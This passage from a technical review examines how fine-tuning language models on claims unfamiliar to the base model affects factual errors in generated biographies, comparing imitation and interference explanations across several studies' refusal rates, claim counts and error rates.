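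change in score = *η* × [*u<sub>y</sub>* · (*u<sub>a</sub>* − *ū*)] × [*k*<sub>new</sub> · *k*<sub>old</sub>]

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and *ū* is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The first bracket measures how strongly the step favours answer *y*. The second measures the overlap between the two names, and it determines which old facts the step affects.

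In an invented example, a training step raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 0.5. If Milan has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena, the score of "Greece" for Milan rises by 0.35. If "Italy" was ahead by only 0.3 and its score doesn't change, the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.45, the score of "Greece" would rise by only about 0.23, and the model would still answer correctly.

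Over many new facts, these small pushes accumulate. Under simplifying assumptions, the chance of forgetting an old fact depends on:

*m* ÷ (*η*√(*S*/*d*))

The margin *m* is the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer, *d* is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and *S* is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old name. The smaller the ratio, the more likely the model is to forget the fact.

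The formula predicts the order of the four results in the table, but it fails if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would give an *S* of at least 202,500. For 10,000 name-like places, *S* cannot exceed 10,000, because no similarity can be greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused a fall of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places. The raw similarities may overstate the relevant overlap, since representations of unrelated text also have much in common. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much.

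*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) complicates the account further. The researchers pretrained a model on two separate sets of made-up facts and then fine-tuned it on new ones. When the new facts overlapped with only one of the old sets, recall of that set stayed mostly intact. Recall of the other set collapsed, then recovered even though the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined. The researchers built the overlap into the facts, so it may differ from the similarity that Kaplan and colleagues measured. But the results show that a model can fail to recall a fact it still stores, and that the facts least like the new ones can be the first it fails to recall.

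### Protecting old facts during fine-tuning

If interference causes the errors, protecting the model's existing predictions should reduce them. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with self-distillation. They trained a model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then trained the model on the full data with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predicted probabilities. Accuracy on known facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% in ordinary SFT.

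In a test with 10,000 name-like places, penalizing changes to the model's parameters barely helped, and accuracy still fell by about 10 points. Preserving the copy's probabilities for only its 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced the fall to about 3 points, while doing the same for 76 random tokens did not help. The benefit therefore came from preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers, which fits the idea that learning new facts makes competing wrong answers more likely.

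Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of varied instructions and answers. They tested it on 229 short questions about facts the base model knew well.

| Training method | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after five passes | Difference from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 82.1% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
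| Updating only the attention layers | 81.7% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

Ordinary SFT reached the highest accuracy, 86.9%, after three passes. Measured from the start of training, it lost only 2.6 points, or about six questions. The comparison had no version of the data without unfamiliar facts, so it shows that the protective methods help with realistic data but not that unfamiliar facts caused the decline. It also did not include a check of the trained models' long answers.

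### Names, wording and the Biography-Reasoning study

The Biography-Reasoning study by Dang and colleagues includes reasoning problems as well as short questions about invented people. For example, the model might have to state what two people studied, name the field each subject belongs to, and say whether the fields match. Only the final answer is scored, so these problems do not test free-text generation either. The study uses the biographies only to teach the model the facts during further pretraining.

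The study does add evidence that errors spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. When Dang and colleagues trained the model on a reasoning problem about unknown people, its accuracy on the same problem for known people fell by 25.6%. They then tested other versions of each problem. For a question about which of two people died first, one version asked who died later, which reverses the meaning but keeps nearly the same words. Another asked which individual died at an earlier date, which keeps the meaning but changes the words. On average, accuracy fell by 16.6% on versions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on versions with the same meaning but different wording. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments concern similarity between names, so these results suggest a separate way for errors to spread.

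That route could matter in biographies because they often reuse phrases such as "was born in" and "graduated from". If training on unfamiliar people weakens the link between such a phrase and the name before it, this could also affect biographies of people with very different names.

Dang and colleagues found that as the share of unknown facts in the training data rose, the model attended less to the person's name when it began to state a fact, and its accuracy fell. Training that discouraged changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors. The lower attention to the name resembles the shortcut Ghosal and colleagues describe, in which a model answers from the wording of the question.

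Other results suggest that the damage occurs outside attention. *How do language models learn facts?* found that attention patterns stayed stable while recall collapsed, and reproduced the main effects in a tiny network with no attention. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of a model's factual memory, accuracy fell as far as in ordinary SFT. But changing those layers also changes the input to later attention layers, so this result doesn't rule out a change in attention.

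The difference matters because a model that merely fails to use a name may still hold the facts about that person. In one of Dang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained first on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data, was nearly as accurate as a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same data in random order worked less well. The known facts at the end also helped with attributes they did not cover, which suggests that they restored the model's use of names in general.

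The timing is also hard to explain by interference alone. Dang and colleagues usually trained for three passes, and they used 20 when they wanted the model to learn most of the unknown facts. Yet three passes were enough to cause the sharp fall in accuracy on an attribute with only unknown training examples. The model may have learned to guess blindly at that attribute and begun to do so for familiar people too, since nothing in the training data rewarded it for recalling what it knew about the person named.

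### What each theory predicts for biographies

Under imitation, the default for an unfamiliar person is a typical biography rather than a single word. A model writes one token at a time, so it can follow whatever pattern is usual in the training biographies of unfamiliar people. If those biographies confidently give a birth date, a university and three awards, the model should supply similar details about other unfamiliar people. Some will be right by chance. In the earlier example, a model that sampled professions at 50%, 30% and 20% would be right 38% of the time if the test subjects had the same mix of professions. An exact birth date would almost always be wrong. The guesses can also depend partly on the prompt, because a name can suggest a person's nationality or sex.

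Developers should then be able to control the result by changing the training answers for unfamiliar people. Training on refusals should raise the refusal rate, and training on answers that give only a profession should lower claim density. Making the same changes to the training biographies of famous people should have much less effect on what the model writes about obscure people. Whether the training answers are true should hardly affect the default, since false details with the same frequencies produce the same blind guess.

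The interference theory predicts new mistakes in biographies of people the base model knows, such as the wrong birthplace for a famous physicist. Details that the model recalls only some of the time should be the most vulnerable. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, accuracy on such facts fell by about 21 points, compared with 13 for well-known facts. Biographies of obscure people should be less affected, because the model has few correct facts about them to lose. The theory does not directly predict a change in refusals or claim density.

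The size of the effect on biographies is hard to predict. Five hundred training biographies with 20 unfamiliar claims each would contain 10,000 new facts, as many as in the graded test with invented places. But those facts would be about only 500 names, whereas Kaplan and colleagues gave each place a single fact. People often share first names and surnames, which should increase the overlap between them, but the graded test did not include people.

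| | Imitation | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| People most affected | Those the base model hardly knows | Those it knows, especially for half-remembered details |
| Refusals and claim density | Follow the training answers about unfamiliar people | No direct effect |
| Adding more unfamiliar examples of the same kind | Little effect once the model has learned the default | More errors |
| Training for longer | Little effect once the model has learned the default | More errors as the model memorises new facts |
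| Likely remedy | Change the training answers about unfamiliar people | Protect what the model already knows |

### Why both may be right

Kaplan and colleagues' results count against the idea that learning to answer unknown questions is enough to damage a model's answers to known ones. They do not refute Kang and colleagues' theory, which mainly concerns unfamiliar questions, because the model trained on Bergadena was not asked to describe an obscure real town. The MMLU and TriviaQA tests also did not measure whether training had erased particular facts the base model had learned. *How do language models learn facts?* found both kinds of error in one setting. Its models gave confident wrong values for people they had not seen in training, and they lost old facts after training on new people.

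The two processes could also reinforce each other. If interference weakens a model's stored facts about a moderately famous person, the model may instead produce the default biography it learned from unfamiliar examples. Self-distillation might prevent this, but it would not by itself teach the model to refuse requests about people it never had facts about. Becker and colleagues therefore treat protecting old facts and changing the claims in the training answers as separate approaches.

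The overall error rate alone may not show which process is at work. In a hypothetical test, a model receives 50 prompts about well-known people and 50 about obscure people, and makes 20 claims in each biography it writes. At first, it answers all 50 prompts about well-known people, with 10% of claims false, and 25 of the 50 about obscure people, with 70% false. The table shows two ways fine-tuning could raise its overall error rate from 30% to 40%.

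| | Error rate, well-known people | Error rate, obscure people | Obscure people described | Overall error rate | False claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 4.5 |
| Imitation: the model stops refusing | 10% | 70% | 100% | 40% | 8 |
| Interference: the model loses known facts | 25% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 6 |

In the imitation case, the model's biographies of each group are as accurate as before, and the overall error rate rises only because more of the biographies describe obscure people. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to report refusals and error rates separately for people who were familiar to the base model and people who were not.

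## Experiments that vary the share of unfamiliar claims

Becker and colleagues tested the two theories by training the base model Qwen 3 4B several times on the same prompts, changing only how many of the claims in the training answers it already knew. The model trained without unfamiliar claims made far fewer false claims about people, mainly because it refused to describe 43% of the people it was asked about.

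### Three versions of the same answers

The training data came from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of requests and human-written answers. Becker and colleagues had already used their question test to label each knowledge-dependent claim as familiar or unfamiliar to the base model. They then made three versions of each answer, in which all, half or none of the knowledge-dependent claims were familiar. Each version kept every claim that needs no particular knowledge, such as an inference from the prompt, and as many randomly chosen knowledge-dependent claims as the ratio allowed.

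Suppose an invented answer has 8 familiar claims, 2 unfamiliar claims and 7 that need no particular knowledge. Its three versions would contain:

| Version | Familiar claims | Unfamiliar claims | Claims needing no particular knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-familiar | 8 | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| Half-familiar | 2 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| All-unfamiliar | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The all-familiar version has the longest answers because unfamiliar claims are scarce. In the real training sets, its answers averaged 16.5 claims, compared with 13.8 and 12.6 for the other two versions. Becker and colleagues name answer length as the one factor they did not control.

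Each training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. In an earlier step, a stronger model had removed the unfamiliar claims from the original answers and returned a refusal if it judged too little was left. For example, one user quoted a lyric and asked which song it came from. The human answer was "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model named U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so the training answer became "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

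### Refusals, length and errors in 500 biographies

On the 500 prompts in Bios, the all-familiar model refused 214 times, the half-familiar model 13 times and the all-unfamiliar model 4 times. The checker rated 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of the claims in their answers as supported, respectively.

Becker and colleagues do not report false claims per prompt, but these figures and the number of supported claims are enough to calculate all three factors behind it. The all-familiar model made 2,679 supported claims. If these were 51.8% of the total, it made about 5,172 claims, of which 2,493 were false, or 5.0 for each of the 500 prompts. The table applies the same calculation to all three models.

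| Bios | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Error rate | False claims per prompt | True claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-familiar | 57.2% | 18.1 | 48.2% | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Half-familiar | 97.4% | 22.2 | 60.5% | 13.1 | 8.5 |
| All-unfamiliar | 99.2% | 19.0 | 60.9% | 11.5 | 7.4 |

The half-familiar model made 2.6 times as many false claims per prompt as the all-familiar model. It answered 1.70 times as many prompts, made 1.23 times as many claims per answer, and had an error rate 1.26 times as high. The change in the share of prompts answered would alone have raised false claims from 5.0 to 8.5 per prompt, the change in error rate to 6.3, and the change in claims per answer to 6.1. Measured on a logarithmic scale, because the three factors multiply, the increase in prompts answered accounts for about 55% of the rise in false claims, the error rate for 24%, and claims per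 answer for 21%.

Becker and colleagues count each refusal as a fully supported answer when calculating FActScore, which exaggerates the difference in accuracy. The all-familiar model scored 69.9% and the half-familiar model 38.7%, a gap of 31 points. Without the refusals, their average precision works out to about 47% and 37%, a gap of 10 points. The all-familiar model also made fewer true claims per prompt, 5.4 compared with 8.5.

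On WildHalu, the same calculation gives a different balance.

| WildHalu | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Error rate | False claims per prompt | True claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-familiar | 80.6% | 15.9 | 15.3% | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Half-familiar | 91.0% | 16.2 | 21.3% | 3.1 | 11.6 |
| All-unfamiliar | 95.6% | 11.8 | 21.0% | 2.4 | 8.9 |

The all-familiar model refused 97 of these 500 prompts, the half-familiar model 45 and the all-unfamiliar model 22. False claims per prompt rose by about 60% from the all-familiar model to the half-familiar model. On a logarithmic scale, the error rate accounts for 70% of that increase, refusals for 26% and claim density for 4%. Refusals probably matter less here because the models hold more information about the subjects, so a tendency to refuse rather than guess affects fewer prompts. The totals in both tables exclude claims that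 the checker marked "not known", so the true claim densities are somewhat higher.

### Why the models stopped refusing

All three models trained on the same 302 refusals, so the number of refusals in training can't explain why one model refused to write 214 biographies and another refused only 4. The difference more likely comes from the answers included in the training data alongside those refusals.

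The prompts that received refusals tended to be less familiar to the base model. It was familiar with 60.9% of the knowledge-dependent claims in their original answers, compared with 81.7% for the other prompts in the full dataset. In the all-familiar training set, the remaining answers stated only facts that the base model had passed a test on, so a model could learn to refuse when the subject was unfamiliar. In the other two sets, answers also stated unfamiliar facts, so unfamiliarity was not a good guide to when to refuse.

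The imitation theory of Kang and colleagues predicts this, and it matches their trivia experiment. The contrast between refused and answered prompts was weaker in Becker and colleagues' data, because many of the 302 refusals had little to do with missing knowledge. In 114 cases, the original answer had lost at most a quarter of its knowledge-dependent claims. One refusal replaced a correct answer to a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food that day could have eaten pizza.

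A separate test, UnknownBench, supports this explanation. It mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no answer because they rest on a false premise or ask about something invented. Becker and colleagues scored refusals by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. The all-familiar model scored 70.4, 74.1 and 71.9 on the three parts of the test, against 67.4, 56.4 and 58.0 for a model trained on the original human answers. On the two parts that ask about invented things, the half-familiar and all-unfamiliar models refused only about as many unanswerable questions as the model trained on the original answers, and a larger share of their refusals were mistaken. Training on unfamiliar claims therefore made these models worse at judging when to refuse and less willing to refuse.

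The number of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses at test time. Becker and colleagues trained two models on the same 3,165 answers, none with unfamiliar claims, but gave one model 302 refusals and the other 100. The first refused to write 252 biographies and the second 66. A developer who removes unfamiliar claims along with most of the refusals would therefore lose much of the effect on test refusals.

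### The models described different people

The error rates of 48.2% and 60.5% were measured on biographies of different groups of people. The all-familiar model described 286 people and the half-familiar model 487. If the all-familiar model mostly refused to describe obscure people, its error rate would be lower even if it wrote about everyone else exactly as the half-familiar model did.

A calculation shows how large this selection effect could be. If the half-familiar model also described all 286 people with the same 48.2% error rate, and its biographies were all equally long, it would need an error rate of about 78% for the other 201 people to reach 60.5% overall.

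Results from another pair of models suggest that 78% is realistic. One model was trained on the original human answers, and the other on the 3,165 answers without unfamiliar claims plus the 302 refusals. Their error rates on Bios were 64.0% and 43.8%, a gap of 20 points. Becker and colleagues also compared the models on the 248 people both described. For these people, the first model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and the second averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, so their error rates were 51% and 44%, a gap of only 8 points. Subtracting these biographies from the first model's totals implies that about 78% of its claims about the people only it described were false.

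Selection thus accounts for about 12 of the 20 points in that comparison, and it could account for the whole 12-point gap between the all-familiar and half-familiar models. Further support comes from the two models that differed only in their number of training refusals. Their error rates were also about 12 points apart, at 43.8% with 302 refusals and 56.1% with 100.

Selection matters less on WildHalu. The model trained on the original answers had an error rate of 23.4%, and the model trained without unfamiliar claims had an error rate of 15.8%. On the 444 subjects that both models described, the rates were 21% and 16%, so about two-thirds of the gap remained.

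The clearest evidence of an effect on the error rate itself comes from comparing models with similar numbers of refusals. Becker and colleagues varied the strictness of their test for familiar claims, removed the claims that failed, and used 100 training refusals each time. Under the usual rule, a claim counts as familiar if at least two of the five questions get supporting answers and at most two get contradicting answers. The table gives the results on Bios, with claims per answer and error rates calculated as before.

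| Rule for keeping a claim in the training answers | Refusals on Bios | Claims per answer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 66 | 15.7 | 56.1% |
| Both answers must state the claim for at least three questions | 65 | 14.8 | 50.2% |
| Usual rule, but contradictions do not count | 38 | 19.4 | 56.8% |
| Usual rule, but no contradictions allowed | 40 | 12.4 | 50.7% |

In each half of the table, the stricter rule lowers the error rate by about 6 points with almost no change in refusals. The models might still have refused different people, but differences in whom they wrote about are a much weaker explanation here. Removing doubtful claims from the training answers seems to make models write more accurate biographies, as well as fewer of them.

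This evidence is limited, partly because the stricter rules also left fewer training answers, with fewer claims in each. Requiring both answers to state a claim for three questions reduced the average number of claims per answer from 16.5 to 13.9, and the number of answers from 3,165 to 2,781. That rule did not lower the error rate on WildHalu, which was 17.7%, compared with 17.2% under the usual rule. Allowing no contradictions gave a lower error rate there than not counting contradictions (15.7% compared with 19.5%), but that model also refused 25 prompts rather than 15.

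### Why removing the familiar claims made little difference

The half-familiar and all-unfamiliar models had almost the same error rates on both test sets. This is weak evidence that the harm from unfamiliar claims levels off once they are half of the total, because the two training sets probably contained similar numbers of unfamiliar claims. In the invented answer above, both versions contain 2. Whenever an answer has at least as many familiar claims as unfamiliar ones, the two versions contain the same unfamiliar claims, and the all-unfamiliar version just leaves out the familiar ones. Most answers should meet this condition, because the base model knew about 80% of the knowledge-dependent claims in the dataset.

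Even the all-unfamiliar answers consisted mostly of claims that need no particular knowledge. The whole dataset had only 8,199 unfamiliar claims. Even if all of them had been in the 1,777 answers, each answer would have averaged 4.6 unfamiliar claims out of 12.6. The experiment therefore compares answers that have no unfamiliar claims with answers that have a few. It can't show what happens as the number grows, and it doesn't test answers made up entirely of unfamiliar facts.

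The Open Assistant experiment shows that a few unfamiliar claims did about as much harm when mixed with familiar claims as they did alone. By contrast, Dang and colleagues had found that known examples of the same attribute gave some protection in short answers. Open Assistant covers so many topics that a familiar claim in one of its answers may rarely show the model how to recall the same kind of fact about someone else.

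The all-unfamiliar model made fewer false claims per prompt than the half-familiar model because its answers were shorter. On WildHalu, it made 11.8 claims per answer, compared with 16.2 for the half-familiar model. Its training answers were also slightly shorter, and it may have learned to match their length. But the length of the training answers can't explain why the all-familiar model wrote the shortest biographies, since its training answers were the longest.

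Differences in which people each model described don't explain those short biographies either. The model trained on the original human answers made about 30 claims per biography for the people whom both models in the earlier comparison described, and about 26 for the others it described. The all-familiar model probably skipped mainly obscure people, which should have raised its average. More plausibly, it learned to leave out details it did not know, as the imitation theory would predict. The uneven training lengths are therefore unlikely to explain its lower error rate, because if longer training answers encourage longer and less accurate biographies, they should have put the all-familiar model at a disadvantage.

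### More training data, with and without unfamiliar claims

Developers can also expose a model to more unfamiliar claims by training it on more data. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (previously titled *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off*). They used LFRQA, a dataset of 14,016 information-seeking questions with human-written answers in seven fields, including biomedicine, finance and technology. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10%, 40%, 70% or all of the dataset, for three passes each time.

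More data also means more training, so the extra training could cause a drop in accuracy. Wu and colleagues therefore made a filtered version of each subset. They used claim-conditioned probability to find the quarter of claims the model was least certain about, and GPT-4o wrote new answers from the remaining claims. At each size, the original and filtered sets had the same prompts and the same number of training passes.

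The table gives the share of claims that the checker judged true.

| Share of LFRQA | Bios, original answers | Bios, filtered answers | WildHalu, original answers | WildHalu, filtered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.5% | 59.7% | 82.2% | 87.1% |
| 40% | 53.4% | 65.5% | 79.0% | 87.7% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 70.0% | 75.3% | 86.5% |
| 100% | 50.2% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 88.9% |

Training on ten times as much data with the original answers lowered the share of true claims by 6 points on Bios and 8 on WildHalu. With the filtered answers, it raised the share by 11 points on Bios and made little difference on WildHalu, so more training was not harmful in itself. Filtering raised the share on Bios by 3 points with the smallest subset and by 20 with the full dataset, as one would expect if the claims that the filter removed caused the harm.

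The decline also appeared after only three passes through the data, fewer than the 5 to 10 at which accuracy usually peaked in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Wu and colleagues did not measure how many unfamiliar facts their models memorised, but three passes were probably too few to memorise most of them. The training questions were not requests for biographies, so the names in them were probably often unlike those in Bios. Both points make imitation a more likely explanation than interference between similar names, although interference through similar wording is still possible.

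### Longer answers and a larger model

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with LIMA added to each subset. LIMA is a set of 1,022 examples chosen for their quality. Its answers are much longer than LFRQA's, averaging 44 claims rather than 9. Adding LIMA to the original answers lowered the share of true claims on Bios by 3 to 6 percentage points at every subset size. With all of LFRQA, for example, the share fell from 50.2% to 46.8%.

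Filtering helped here too, by 10 to 17 points on Bios, but the share of true claims no longer rose steadily with more data and stayed between 61% and 64%. This is possibly because the filter covers only purely information-seeking requests, which make up 171 of LIMA's examples, so the rest kept any unfamiliar claims they had. Training on LIMA may also have led the model to write longer biographies, which tend to have higher error rates.

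A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, did not follow the same pattern. On Bios, its share of true claims rose from 41.1% with a tenth of the original LFRQA answers to 49.6% with all of them. On WildHalu, the share hardly changed. The benefit of filtering on Bios shrank rather than grew with more data, from 14 points with the smallest training set to 5 with the largest.

Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models find more of the training data unfamiliar. This is plausible, but they can't test it with their filter, which marks a quarter of the claims as uncertain for any model. Their suggestion also wouldn't explain why the smallest subset was the worst for Qwen. Perhaps about 1,400 examples were too few to teach Qwen to write good biographies, and the benefit of more examples outweighed the harm from their unfamiliar claims.

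Some of the variation may also be noise. Wu and colleagues trained another group of models on the original answers with a list of uncertain claims added at the end, then scored only the part before the list. That part was unchanged in the training answers, so large differences from ordinary training would be unexpected, but scores differed by an average of 3.5 points on Bios and 3.1 on WildHalu. Filtering changed scores by an average of 11.3 and 6.4 points. Llama's gains of 12 to 21 points on Bios with the larger LFRQA subsets are well beyond this variation, while Qwen's gains of 4 to 6 points with the two largest subsets are not much larger than it. Still, filtering improved scores on both test sets for all 16 combinations of model and training data, which would be unlikely if it had no effect.

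### What filtering took away

The filtered models' answers were also less helpful in many cases. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from a model trained only on LIMA, and told it to ignore correctness. A score of 50 means the two models were equally helpful. Llama trained on all the original LFRQA answers scored 15.6 on Bios, and filtering lowered this to 10.0. With LIMA added, the score fell from 26.3 to 12.8. Qwen again differed, with helpfulness rising in 11 of 16 comparisons even though its answers also became more accurate.

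Wu and colleagues do not report refusals or the number of claims per answer, so it is unclear what made Llama's answers less helpful. The model may have given fewer details, made vaguer statements or refused more often. Filtering could have taught it to refuse, because GPT-4o was supposed to write an apology whenever the model was uncertain about every claim in an answer. The share of true claims could then have risen partly because the model stopped describing obscure people.

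However, the filter can reduce errors without increasing refusals. When Becker and colleagues applied it to Open Assistant, their model's error rate fell from 64% to 55%, while the number of biographies it refused fell from 4 to 3. The number of claims per biography also fell, from about 28 to 22.

Removing a quarter of the claims changes how familiar the answers are, but it also makes them shorter. The wording differs too, because GPT-4o rewrote the filtered answers, while human writers wrote the originals. Either difference could affect how a model writes biographies. Isolating the effect of unfamiliarity would require another set of answers from which GPT-4o removed a random quarter of the claims.

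Becker and colleagues' main experiment partly avoids this problem. All three of its training sets contained shortened answers, and the all-familiar answers were the longest, so brevity in training can't explain the lower error rate of the model trained on them. The experiment's weakness is that its models described such different groups of people. Wu and colleagues' results may have the same weakness, but without the refusal counts we can't tell how much of Llama's 20-point gain comes from better biographies and how much from describing fewer people.

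## Experiments that vary the source of the training biographies

Researchers can also change how familiar the training data is by changing its source. A biography that a model writes from memory should contain fewer facts new to that model than one based on Wikipedia, though it will also contain more falsehoods. A pilot experiment from 2024 found a slightly higher error rate after training on Wikipedia-based biographies. A larger study from 2025 removed the false claims from the models' own biographies and found that training on Wikipedia-based ones led to a much higher error rate than training on the corrected set.

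### Biographies written with and without retrieval

Lin and colleagues ran the pilot on the base model Llama 2 7B. They chose 500 people of varied nationality, profession and fame, and had a larger chat model write sample biographies of five. With these samples in its prompt, the base model wrote ten biographies for each of the other 495. It then wrote another ten for each person with Wikipedia passages placed before the request. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base model on each set of 4,950 biographies and tested both copies on the 183 people from Min and colleagues' study.

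| Model | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Pooled error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 | 60% |
| Base model, with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 46% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 | 62% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 64% |

The model trained on the retrieval-based biographies made two more claims per biography than the other fine-tuned model, and nearly all of the extra claims were false. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the rise in false claims comes from the larger number of claims and one-third from the higher error rate.

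Lin and colleagues call this model "significantly less factual", but they compare only average scores and report no error bars or significance test. A rough calculation suggests that the gap could be due to chance. Suppose the two models' precision for the same person typically differs by 20 points in either direction. With 183 people, the average difference would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and chance would produce a gap of 2.2 points or more about one time in seven. Retraining the models could change the scores further.

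The lack of any improvement is more informative than the small decline. Retrieval made the base model's own biographies much more accurate, but training on such biographies did not make the fine-tuned model more accurate about other people. The imitation theory predicts this, because a model can learn little about 183 people from true facts about 495 others, but it can copy the confident, detailed style when writing about anyone.

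The pilot is a weak test of unfamiliarity because both training sets probably contained many claims that the base model did not know. If the base model was as inaccurate about the training people as about the test people, around 60% of the claims it wrote from memory were false, and many must have been guesses. Lin and colleagues say only that unknown information is the likely cause. Becker and colleagues nevertheless cite the pilot as evidence that the short-answer effect extends to long texts.

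### Wikipedia text and the models' own text

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* made the comparison with many more people and tighter controls. It trained three small chat models (Mistral 7B Instruct, Gemma 7B Instruct and Llama 2 7B Chat) on biographies of 7,207 people. The biographies came either from the opening section of each person's Wikipedia page or from the model being trained, which wrote ten per person.

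The researchers split both kinds of text into atomic claims, selected some of the claims, and had another model merge them into a new paragraph. They selected claims in several ways:

- **Supported claims:** an automatic checker, MiniCheck, kept the claims in the model's biographies that the person's full Wikipedia page supported. The researchers assumed that all claims from Wikipedia itself were correct.
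- **Claims the probe accepts:** the study's hidden-state probe kept the claims that it predicted were true. They applied this filter to both sources.
- **Random claims:** a control version kept claims from the model's biographies whether or not they were true.

For each training biography, the researchers limited every version to the same number of claims. They tested the models on 932 other people and repeated the procedure with three random seeds. The table gives the average results for three of the versions. Its last two columns are products of the other figures, without the covariance term.

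| Model | Training biographies | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Error rate | False claims per prompt | True claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Wikipedia | 73.1% | 10.1 | 45.1% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Mistral | Own, random claims | 71.5% | 12.5 | 46.6% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Mistral | Own, supported claims | 72.4% | 11.2 | 30.5% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Gemma | Wikipedia | 60.1% | 9.4 | 63.8% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
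| Gemma | Own, random claims | 52.1% | 7.8 | 56.7% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemma | Own, supported claims | 47.0% | 8.1 | 42.2% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 | Wikipedia | 97.8% | 15.5 | 67.1% | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama 2 | Own, random claims | 94.4% | 15.5 | 57.8% | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 | Own, supported claims | 90.9% | 13.2 | 39.5% | 4.7 | 7.3 |

The Mistral results are the easiest to interpret because neither refusals nor the number of claims can explain the difference in error rate. The model trained on Wikipedia text refused about as often as the one trained on its own supported claims (26.9% and 27.6% of prompts), and its biographies contained about one fewer claim. Its error rate was nearly 15 points higher. The standard deviation across random seeds was below half a point for both models, so the difference is not noise from retraining.

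Gemma and Llama 2 had larger gaps in error rate, of 22 and 28 points, but the fine-tuned versions of each also refused at different rates. Some of the gap could arise because the Wikipedia-trained models described more obscure people. This effect would be largest if the Wikipedia-trained model described everyone the other model described, plus additional people about whom every claim was false. In that case, if all the Wikipedia-trained Llama 2 model's biographies were equally long, leaving out the additional people would lower its error rate only from 67% to 65%, still 25 points above the other model's. The same calculation for Gemma leaves a gap of 11 or 12 points.

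### Where the refusals came from

A model trained on Wikipedia text refused a quarter of requests, even though Wikipedia had information about everyone in the training set. The length control probably caused these refusals. If a filter rejected every claim in one version of a training biography, the permitted length for all the versions fell to zero. The researchers replaced any biography without claims with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" followed by the person's name.

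Two other results fit this explanation. In a side experiment with TriviaQA, where each answer is a single claim, the models trained on all the correct answers never refused. When trained only on the correct answers that the probe accepted, Mistral refused 43% of questions and Llama 2 refused 74%. For the Llama 2 biographies, the probe rejected every claim from Wikipedia, so the researchers presumably ignored that version when they set the lengths, since otherwise every biography would have become a refusal. The Llama 2 model trained on Wikipedia text refused only 2.2% of requests.

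With this control, the different versions were trained on similar refusals, which makes their error rates easier to compare. For the same reason, the study can't show how often a model would refuse after training on unedited Wikipedia biographies.

Mistral's refusal rates were similar, whereas in Becker and colleagues' main experiment, models trained on equal numbers of refusals differed widely in how often they refused. One possible reason is that Mistral's training refusals were easier to learn from, because they probably replaced biographies of the people it knew least about. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* warns that if a model knows less about people of some genders or races, training on refusals may teach it to refuse requests about them more often.

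### Shorter biographies and mostly false training text

All the fine-tuned models wrote far less than the original chat models. Before fine-tuning, Mistral made 63 claims per biography, 70% of them false, and almost never refused. That is about 44 false claims and 18 true ones per prompt, compared with 3.3 false and 4.1 true after training on Wikipedia text. This comparison alone does not show that training on true facts made Mistral more accurate.

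Training on the random-claims version, however, lowered Mistral's error rate to 46.6%, almost as far as training on Wikipedia text did. Around 70% of the claims in this version were false, if Mistral was as inaccurate about the people in the training set as about those in the test. Shorter answers and more refusals can therefore account for nearly all of Mistral's improvement. For Gemma and Llama 2, training on the mostly false biographies gave error rates 7 and 9 points lower than training on Wikipedia text did.

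Removing false claims from the models' own biographies still lowered error rates by 15 to 18 points. This is compatible with the imitation theory, even though that theory holds that the truth of the training answers hardly matters. A claim that a model produced from memory and that Wikipedia confirms is usually one the model knew, so removing the false claims also removes most of the guesses and leaves text that is more familiar as well as more accurate.

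### Book plots and medical terms

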